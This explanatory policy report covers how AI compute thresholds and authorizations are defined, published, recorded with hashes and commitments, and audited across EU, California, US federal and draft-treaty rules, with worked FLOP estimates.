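# How AI compute limits and authorizations can be published, recorded and audited

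## What a compute authorization is and who gives it

A compute authorization is a decision to allow, limit or refuse a use of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators, AI companies and data center operators all make these decisions. For example, an official in Washington may license a shipment of AI chips to a buyer in China, or a research director may lend one team 5,000 chips for a month and refuse another team's request. Outsiders rarely see these decisions, and when they do, they have few ways to check whether anyone followed them.

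### Compute as a point of control

Compute means the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. A FLOP count measures total work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Ten thousand hypothetical chips, each doing 10^15 (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) FLOP per second, would need to run continuously for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. A bill now before the US Congress would cover models trained with more than that total.

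Most AI compute goes into training or inference. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running through data repeatedly and adjusting the weights a little each time. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A training run ends, so its FLOP have a definite total, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. Lawmakers have mostly applied compute thresholds, meaning amounts of compute above which a rule applies, to training.

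*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the usual case for controlling compute rather than data or algorithms. The most capable models need enormous amounts of compute. According to the brief, training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. The chips sit in large data centers, which are easier to find than a dataset. A government can keep chips from a buyer, which is harder to do with code because anyone can copy it. Inspectors can measure a chip's speed, its memory and its links to other chips. Production is also concentrated in a few firms, and one of them, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

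Developers can get around these controls. The same brief notes that they can rent data center capacity in another country. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early technical design for monitoring training runs, acknowledges that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features that monitoring needs. The design also does not monitor small training runs, and people can copy a finished model's weights undetected.

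A more basic problem is that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware. Shavit points out that they differ at most in code and data. A FLOP count measures the size of a run but not its purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on using such limits in regulation, therefore defends compute only as a first filter. It argues that compute correlates with capability and risk, that regulators can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. A developer who crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and submit to closer scrutiny, such as model evaluations. The results of that scrutiny, rather than the FLOP count, should determine which precautions the developer takes.

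### Rule, decision, record and check

People discussing compute limits often conflate the rule, the decision, the record and the check, which can each go wrong separately. Suppose a country's rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without the regulator's approval. On 3 March the regulator decides to let Company A train one model with up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. An official then writes an allocation record, which states who may use how much compute, for what, under which rule and by whose decision. Months later an inspector checks the record against evidence of what Company A's chips did. An official can apply a good rule badly, or make a sound decision and never record it. Somebody can alter an accurate record. Company A can also use its chips for something else even though the record is flawless.

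*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a real case from the past year of American chip exports. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Under that rule, the Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers. By 11 May 2026 its approvals for Chinese buyers covered nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

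The public learned those totals on 19 November, when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that the government ordinarily keeps secret. The records showed only permissions. As of May, none of the 880,000 approved chips had shipped, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

Checking also went badly. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and large Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China, but the department did not add it to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said earlier in the year that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him on that claim at a Senate hearing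 on 3 December. Huang's assurance was a weak check because Nvidia was vouching for its own customer, but senators had no better evidence to compare it with.

### Who decides today

Export-control agencies decide who may own advanced chips. They count hardware without measuring how much computation it does, so a thousand chips count the same whether they sit idle or run for a year. An owner can also let others use its chips. Chinese developers had been renting time on restricted chips in data centers outside China, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address that loophole.

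Companies decide nearly everything else. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned. Inside a company the natural unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip used for one hour. Managers divide GPU-hours among training, experiments, safety tests and customers' requests, and no agency licenses how they do it.

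Cloud providers, which rent out chips, could become a third group that decides on authorizations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as promising a model in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The cloud provider would confirm the notification before providing large-scale compute. Governments could later turn this into a licensing system, so that only registered developers could rent compute at that scale. The board calls the scheme technically feasible but does not address its politics.

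The European Union and California have written training thresholds into law. Developers who cross them take on legal duties but do not appear to need permission for the training itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives examples of such duties in its comparison of American state laws with a federal draft that closely follows them. Under the draft, a developer does not have to wait for approval, but it must publish a safety framework and review it every year, issue a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and set up confidential channels for reporting serious incidents.

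The US government has blocked public access to AI models without limiting compute. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It rescinded the controls at the end of the month. An executive order that month asked developers to voluntarily submit models for government review before release. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the president as favoring "self-policing".

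### What the bills in Congress would change

Three bills would give the federal government stronger powers. Hashim and colleagues compared them and found that all three include a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and a power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in how directly they address compute.

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act contains a power that could turn into a cap on training compute. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". That phrase does not name compute, but compute is the most obvious input. The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block the release of a model that seems unacceptably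 dangerous. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), stresses a narrower "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That authority would take effect almost at once, while most of the act would take effect after 18 months.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the verification. This is a true license, but it covers the release, so the developer would already have used the training compute by the time the regulator decided.

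In the FRONTIER Act, compute determines who has to comply. The July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Developers who spend more on AI fall into higher tiers. As introduced, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

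A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of FLOP. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems whose training costs over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and whose operators earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident.

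None of this is law as of early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and its sponsors published the outline on 19 November. Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. The FRONTIER Act has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published a revised summary in November, but the other, a Republican, has not signed on to the changes. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses, and the president, AP writes, has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

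### The developer's word

Under the European and Californian thresholds, and under any of these bills that passes, a regulator would mostly learn that a run has crossed the line from the developer's own report. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, object that such documentation rules depend on trust in the provider's claims, because a developer has had no technical means of proving to another party how it trained a model. They expect even honest firms to under-report, since competition is intense and AI development involves many unplanned changes. They argue from incentives and name no company that has understated its compute. But without a check, a regulator could not tell whether the industry was reporting honestly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

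Shavit describes the problem in terms that researchers still find useful: one party, the prover, makes a claim about its compute, and another, the verifier, checks it. He assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The prover can be a company facing its own government or a state facing another state, as in nuclear inspections. The verifier's task is to require a small set of actions that would expose a violation with high probability.

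### Hash, signature and commitment

Three standard tools from cryptography keep the prover from changing its story later.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good formula nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Under the widely used SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single digit in an allocation record would likewise change its hash. Aguirre and Millet use hashes to let someone who holds a training dataset confirm that it is the one the developer named.

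A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common scheme, a regulator writes an approval whose hash is 4. The regulator's secret key is 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. It raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as the signature. Any reader can raise 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divide by 33 and get the remainder 4, the hash of the approval. If the company has since edited the text so that its hash is 5, the reader still gets 4 from the signature and can see that the two don't match. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, which keeps outsiders from working out the secret one, but anyone who steals it can sign files as the regulator.

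A commitment is a short value that a party publishes to lock in the contents of a record without yet revealing it. For example, on 1 March a company writes down "Run 17: 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP", adds a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes only the hash. In September an auditor asks for the record. The company hands over the line and the random number, and the auditor hashes them and compares the result with the hash from March. If somebody had lowered the figure to 5.0 × 10^25 over the summer, the hashes would differ. Without the random number, a rival could hash every figure from 0.1 to 99.9, only 999 attempts, and see which one matched.

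If the system is carelessly designed, the company could publish several commitments for the same run and later reveal whichever suits it. Verifiers therefore want a single public list of commitments, which a structure called a Merkle tree can represent with one short value. A commitment also can't correct a figure that was false when the company committed to it. If the chips did 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in Run 17 and an employee wrote 8.0 × 10^25, the auditor in September will still find that the revealed figure matches the commitment.

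## Writing and publishing the rule

An auditor who opens a commitment can confirm that a company hasn't changed its figure since March, but the auditor also needs to know which figure the rule requires. In Company A's case, the rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without the regulator's approval. Company A trains a model for a month, has the partly trained model write practice problems, and then trains it further on those problems. The rule doesn't specify whether the compute used to write the problems counts toward the limit, or whether the second round of training is a new run with its own allowance.

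Outsiders can apply a rule without phoning the regulator only if its text answers eight questions:

- In what unit does the rule measure compute, and do low-precision operations (rougher arithmetic on shorter numbers) count in full?
- Which computations go into the total?
- When must somebody measure or estimate it: before the run, at the end, or at release?
- What amount, or what other fact, triggers the rule?
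- What must a developer then do, or stop doing?
- Who or what is exempt?
- Who decides doubtful cases?
- Who can change the rule, and what happens to runs already under way?

### Three published texts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July, explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. They do not bind developers or the courts. *California SB 53* (2025) is a state law enacted in September. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft treaty to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No government has adopted it.

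| Question | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | FLOP, all equal whatever the precision | Integer or floating-point operations | FLOP, as the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number, whichever is higher |
| What counts | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities, with listed exclusions | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Any process that optimizes the model's parameters |
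| Moment | Estimate before the main run, then keep watch | From the start of training, if the developer intends to cross the line | Report before the run starts |
| Trigger | 10^23 for a general-purpose model, 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | 10^26, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^22 for monitoring; bans above 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of older models |
| Consequence | Documentation and a copyright policy; above 10^25 also notice within two weeks, evaluations, incident reports and security | Transparency reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | Prior written approval, or prohibition above the upper limits |
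| Exemptions | Lighter duties for open-source models without systemic risk | Models without general abilities fall outside the definition | Carve-outs, for example for medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Who decides | The Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice | The developer judges its own status first | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Who changes it | The Commission | The state legislature | The technical body's director, then the governing council |

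The EU text goes furthest in defining the total. If a developer has a model write 100 training texts and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, provided the texts are not public. The total excludes compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments, and training the "parent" model in distillation, where developers train a model to imitate another, usually larger one. The developer's estimate need only be accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer can honestly report a total just under the threshold for a run that was just over it.

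California's definition lists the original run and later modifications but does not mention generated data. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training and 2 × 10^25 on generating private practice texts would exceed 10^26 only if a court counted the texts as part of the training. The treaty's definition of a training run includes large searches for the best training settings, which a developer under the EU guidelines could probably leave out as exploratory research.

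All three texts require the developer to look ahead. Under the EU guidelines, the two weeks for notifying the Commission start when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when it becomes known that it will. A company that budgets 2 × 10^25 FLOP in January for a run ending in June must notify the Commission in January, give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at that number. A company that budgets 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later extends the run must notify the Commission once it can foresee crossing the threshold.

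SB 53 also covers developers who intend to cross its compute threshold, but it does not require them to disclose a compute total. The transparency report covers items such as the release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments. An outsider who knows the threshold is 10^26 operations may therefore have no figure to compare with it. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to favor definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

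Under the EU's rule for modified models, whether a company becomes a provider can depend on whether another company disclosed its training compute. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the modification takes 1.5 × 10^25, the modification uses a quarter of the original compute, so the modifier does not take on those duties. But if the modifier cannot know or estimate the original total, the guidelines substitute a limit of a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk. The same modification uses more than four times that limit.

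The Commission treats its thresholds as presumptions. A model trained only to play chess does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a sufficiently versatile model does even below 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, a developer can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but the developer must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for rebutting the presumption, because it considers the risk to remain despite them.

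The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and either side can refuse. The inspectors also check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list. Article IV sets no deadline for their answer. Developers could train below 10^22 FLOP without oversight.

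Even careful drafters make clerical mistakes that confuse readers. In the July text, the passage that introduces the 10^23 criterion refers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but paragraph 115 is about enforcement in the first year and the definition is in paragraph 118. A later passage refers to paragraph 60 for the one-third criterion, which is in paragraph 63. Presumably somebody inserted paragraphs late and did not update the references. A regulator can catch such mistakes with little effort by giving the draft to someone who had no part in writing it and asking them to classify five invented training runs.

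### A rule kept secret

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, meaning their skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

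Here the trigger is a capability rather than an amount of compute, but the eight questions still apply. The order sets out who decides and roughly what follows, but not what the benchmark measures or what score triggers coverage. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The order did not classify the accompanying framework, which explains how the reviews work. The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but withheld it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes some of its contents, based on sources briefed on White House meetings about it. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining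 either, and excludes open models. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published on Mondaq, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter on 12 June, ten days after the order. The department uses these letters to notify a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5.

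The government sent the first letter over a specific security concern. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Users could then have used the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attack code. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold.

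The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are plausible ones. A published list of test attacks would show rival states what the NSA can detect and let developers tune a model to fall just short of the threshold. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that an early look at new models could help the government with both cyberattack and defense, which it would want to keep private. The article also says that officials probably have little to hide yet. These arguments justify hiding the test questions, but they are weaker for the threshold and barely apply to an unclassified document about procedure.

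De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that security review before release is reasonable, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) objects to review without public terms. She says a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review its model. She also asks how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. She proposes a fixed list of possible outcomes, each with written reasons, and release by default when the time limit expires.

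The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the June letter no developer could treat the review as voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it needed the administration's approval to launch it broadly. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favors established companies. It reports that more than 25 organizations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework after officials had previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

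De Mooy writes that American export rules have for decades published technical limits, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Total Processing Performance, one such measure, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its figure is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A seller can calculate this and compare it with the published limit to see whether it needs a license, without learning anything about how spies might use the chip.

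The analogy is weaker for a model's hacking ability, which nobody can look up on a data sheet. A developer has to test for it, and the government wants to keep those tests secret. De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on compute or broad capabilities, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The secret benchmark would then determine the result of that review.

Commerce could also publish an export category for such models. Mayer Brown suggests a holding category, numbered 0Y521, that would show all developers which technical parameters concern the government. According to a Harvard Law Review essay on the June letters, Commerce probably could not have listed the models in an existing category, because in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created one for model weights.

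### The dispute over compute thresholds

De Mooy's public screen would face the main objection to every compute threshold, which is that FLOP are a poor guide to what a model can do, partly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's upper one. A single advance can also cut the requirement sharply. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold.

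Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's output, is another way around the count. Under the EU guidelines, the small model's total includes only the compute used to generate that output and to train the small model, even if the developer used 10^26 FLOP on the large one. Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it compute for longer on each question, which doesn't add to its training total.

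There is already evidence that a strong model can stay below a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and describe it as near the state of the art in August 2025.

Defenders such as Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that a compute threshold is only a first filter. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, while a developer can estimate FLOP from the run's budget. De Mooy would keep compute as a screen if regulators paired it with capability tests and checks for important changes after training.

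This reply is convincing only if regulators can catch dangerous models that the compute threshold misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute. SB 53 does not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the legislature conceded that smaller models might need further legislation. The draft treaty depends most heavily on the threshold because the threshold defines what is banned. It therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, a far more intrusive measure that its drafters admit they are not excited about.

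A filter should also be set low, because a harmless model it catches can be cleared, while a dangerous one it misses may never be examined. Proposals vary widely on how low. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, alongside the 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which only required developers to report. A threshold that makes sense for a reporting duty would be far too restrictive as a ban, so comparing the numbers is of little use without knowing what each one triggers.

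### Updating the number

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two reasons. Developers use more compute each year, so more models cross it. Algorithms also improve, so models just below it become more capable each year. Regulators who want to single out a few leading developers should raise the threshold over time, while those who want to hold capabilities below a certain level should lower it. Scher and colleagues favor lowering it, whereas SB 53 implies raising it, since the Department of Technology must advise on keeping the definition at the frontier of development.

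Counts of models show how quickly the number above a threshold is growing. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, though they had confident compute figures for only some models because developers publish so little. The total is certainly higher now. The Commission should be able to count models above 10^25 FLOP from the notifications it receives. California can't do the same above 10^26 because it doesn't collect training compute totals under SB 53.

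The texts also differ in who can change the threshold and how quickly. In California, the Department of Technology makes recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the law. This protects developers from sudden changes but is slow. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, proposed amendments to the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

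In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a binding measure that the AI Act empowers it to adopt. It can change the 10^23 threshold more easily, because that threshold exists only in the guidelines, which the Commission may amend or withdraw whenever it sees the need.

Under the treaty's emergency procedure, the head of the technical body could change a FLOP limit at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Officials could respond quickly to an unexpected algorithm without making a hasty limit permanent, but either country could let a justified change expire by withholding its approval.

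A legislator could instead write a formula into the law, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January. Developers could plan years ahead, and no official would need to act. But the threshold would fall quickly. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100 chips can do 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Scher and colleagues expect that, if algorithms kept improving at this pace, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

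If the threshold were classified, the NSA could halve or double it without outsiders noticing. Developers who had planned a model around the old threshold would learn about the change only if an official chose to tell them.

### Keeping a version history

When a regulator changes a rule, it should publish the old text, the new text, the reason for the change, the date it takes effect and how it affects decisions already made. Regulators seldom put all of this in one place. For example, the EU's consultation draft of April 2025 set a criterion of 10^22, which the final guidelines raised to 10^23. A footnote in the final guidelines gives the reason for the change but not the old figure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, with a justification, but doesn't require them to keep the previous version online.

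The table below sets out the EU change next to an invented one, in which the regulator tightens the rule that covers Company A.

| Entry | EU criterion for general-purpose models | Invented approval rule, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | More than 10^22 FLOP (draft) | "Nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without approval." |
| New text | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | "Nobody may train a model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP without approval. Compute used to generate private training data counts." |
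| Reason | The smaller models used as examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, which the Commission thought unrepresentative | Developers now reach last year's 10^26 capabilities with about a third of the compute |
| Date of effect | 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply | Published 1 September; applies to runs that start on or after 1 January |
| Past decisions | None under the draft; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply | Company A's approval for 3 × 10^26 FLOP stands. Company B's exemption for a run of 6 × 10^25 holds only if the run starts before 1 January |

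Regulators are most likely to forget the last row. In May, Company B asked whether its planned run needed approval, and an official correctly said it didn't. If version 2 didn't address such answers, Company B could start the run in February, and the company and the regulator could then disagree in good faith about whether it had permission.

Each decision should also cite the version of the rule it is based on and that version's hash. An auditor who examines Company B's run two years later can then fetch version 1, use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it, and judge the official's answer by the rule in force in May.

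## Counting compute against a threshold

Company B told the regulator that its run would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers have to estimate such figures, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission accepts either method.

### Two ways to estimate a run

The architecture estimate starts from the model. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training text, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (another word for a weight), or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much, another 4 FLOP. The total is therefore about

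C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula suits dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so P then counts only the active ones.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues checked this figure in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (Heim and Koessler's paper has the same title). Their more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation for long texts, gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

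The hardware estimate starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilization, or the average share of peak speed that the chips reach. Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, they would need 27 days at full speed to do 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and utilization in language model training is usually between 20 and 60 percent. The two estimates therefore agree if the run lasted 60 days at 45 percent utilization, or 90 days at 30 percent. If Meta had declared a 35-day run, the chips would have needed 77 percent utilization, which is above the usual range, and an auditor should have asked how Meta achieved it.

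A developer can make the architecture estimate before training starts and split it by stage, but a regulator can check it only by seeing the model's design and the size of its dataset, which companies guard closely. The hardware estimate needs less sensitive information and includes everything the chips did, but it can't separate two uses that shared the same chips.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods of estimating compute on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both estimates, while the Commission asks for only one. They also want regulators to compare the geometric mean of the two with the threshold, though their annex recommends the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above the EU's 10^25 threshold and the harmonic mean is just below it.

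### What a mismatch tells an auditor

*EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a small model for the Italian market, gives enough detail to compare the methods. In the first training stage, the developers trained about 3 billion active parameters on 600 billion tokens, which comes to 1.08 × 10^22 FLOP by the simple formula. They used 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for about eight days, at an average of 70.74 trillion FLOP per second each, which comes to 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP. The hardware estimate is 16 percent higher, which is not surprising given the rounding and the work that the formula leaves out.

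If the hardware estimate is much higher than the architecture estimate, this suggests that the chips also did work missing from the token count, such as generating practice texts or training another model. The developer may also have overstated utilization. If the architecture estimate is much higher, the declared chips could not have done the declared training in the time, so the developer has probably left out chips or hours. Either mismatch can have an innocent cause, but the auditor can use it to decide what to ask.

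Developers often calculate utilization from the number of tokens processed per second. A hardware estimate that uses this figure largely repeats the architecture estimate, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates. The auditor needs utilization from another source, such as chip logs. Developers also supply all the inputs themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews threshold rules in three jurisdictions, found no independent technical check on reported figures in any of them.

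Utilization is also easy to get wrong by a factor of two. In one worked example, the Commission assumes 50 percent utilization for a model that took 370,000 H100-hours and estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the roughly 21 percent that EngGPT2's developers measured, the total would be 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

A newer run shows the same problem. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the information company Thomson Reuters further trained an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on Nvidia B200 chips. They followed the Commission's hardware formula stage by stage:

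| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on text | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Training on preferred answers | 64 | 16 | 66% | 0.05 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208, plus 32 for judge models | 64 | 35% | 0.43 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224, plus 32 for judge models | 137 | 56% | 1.60 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

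The team measured utilization on a smaller sister model. The figures for the two reinforcement learning stages are uncertain by 16.5 and 19.3 percentage points. If the errors for all stages went in the same direction, the total would shift by about 17 percent.

The 85 percent in the first row is more doubtful because it is well above the usual range. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters, so 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP implies about 2.5 trillion tokens, as many as EngGPT2's entire pre-training. If Thomson's dataset was much smaller, the 85 percent probably measures how often the chips were busy rather than how close they came to peak speed, and the true total is lower. Chen and colleagues give the architecture formula as a cross-check but don't report a result from it. Such an error would not matter here because the total is far below 10^25, but for a run near the threshold, an auditor would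 need the token count.

### What goes into the total

Neither formula specifies which computations to include. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts all compute that adds to a model's capabilities. For the 10^23 threshold, the annex to its guidelines counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Compute used to generate a developer's private synthetic training text therefore counts toward the higher threshold but not the lower one.

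Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a stricter standard, because they expect developers to move work into whatever category the rules exempt. It has seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and money that the developer spends on the project.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
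4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemized reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

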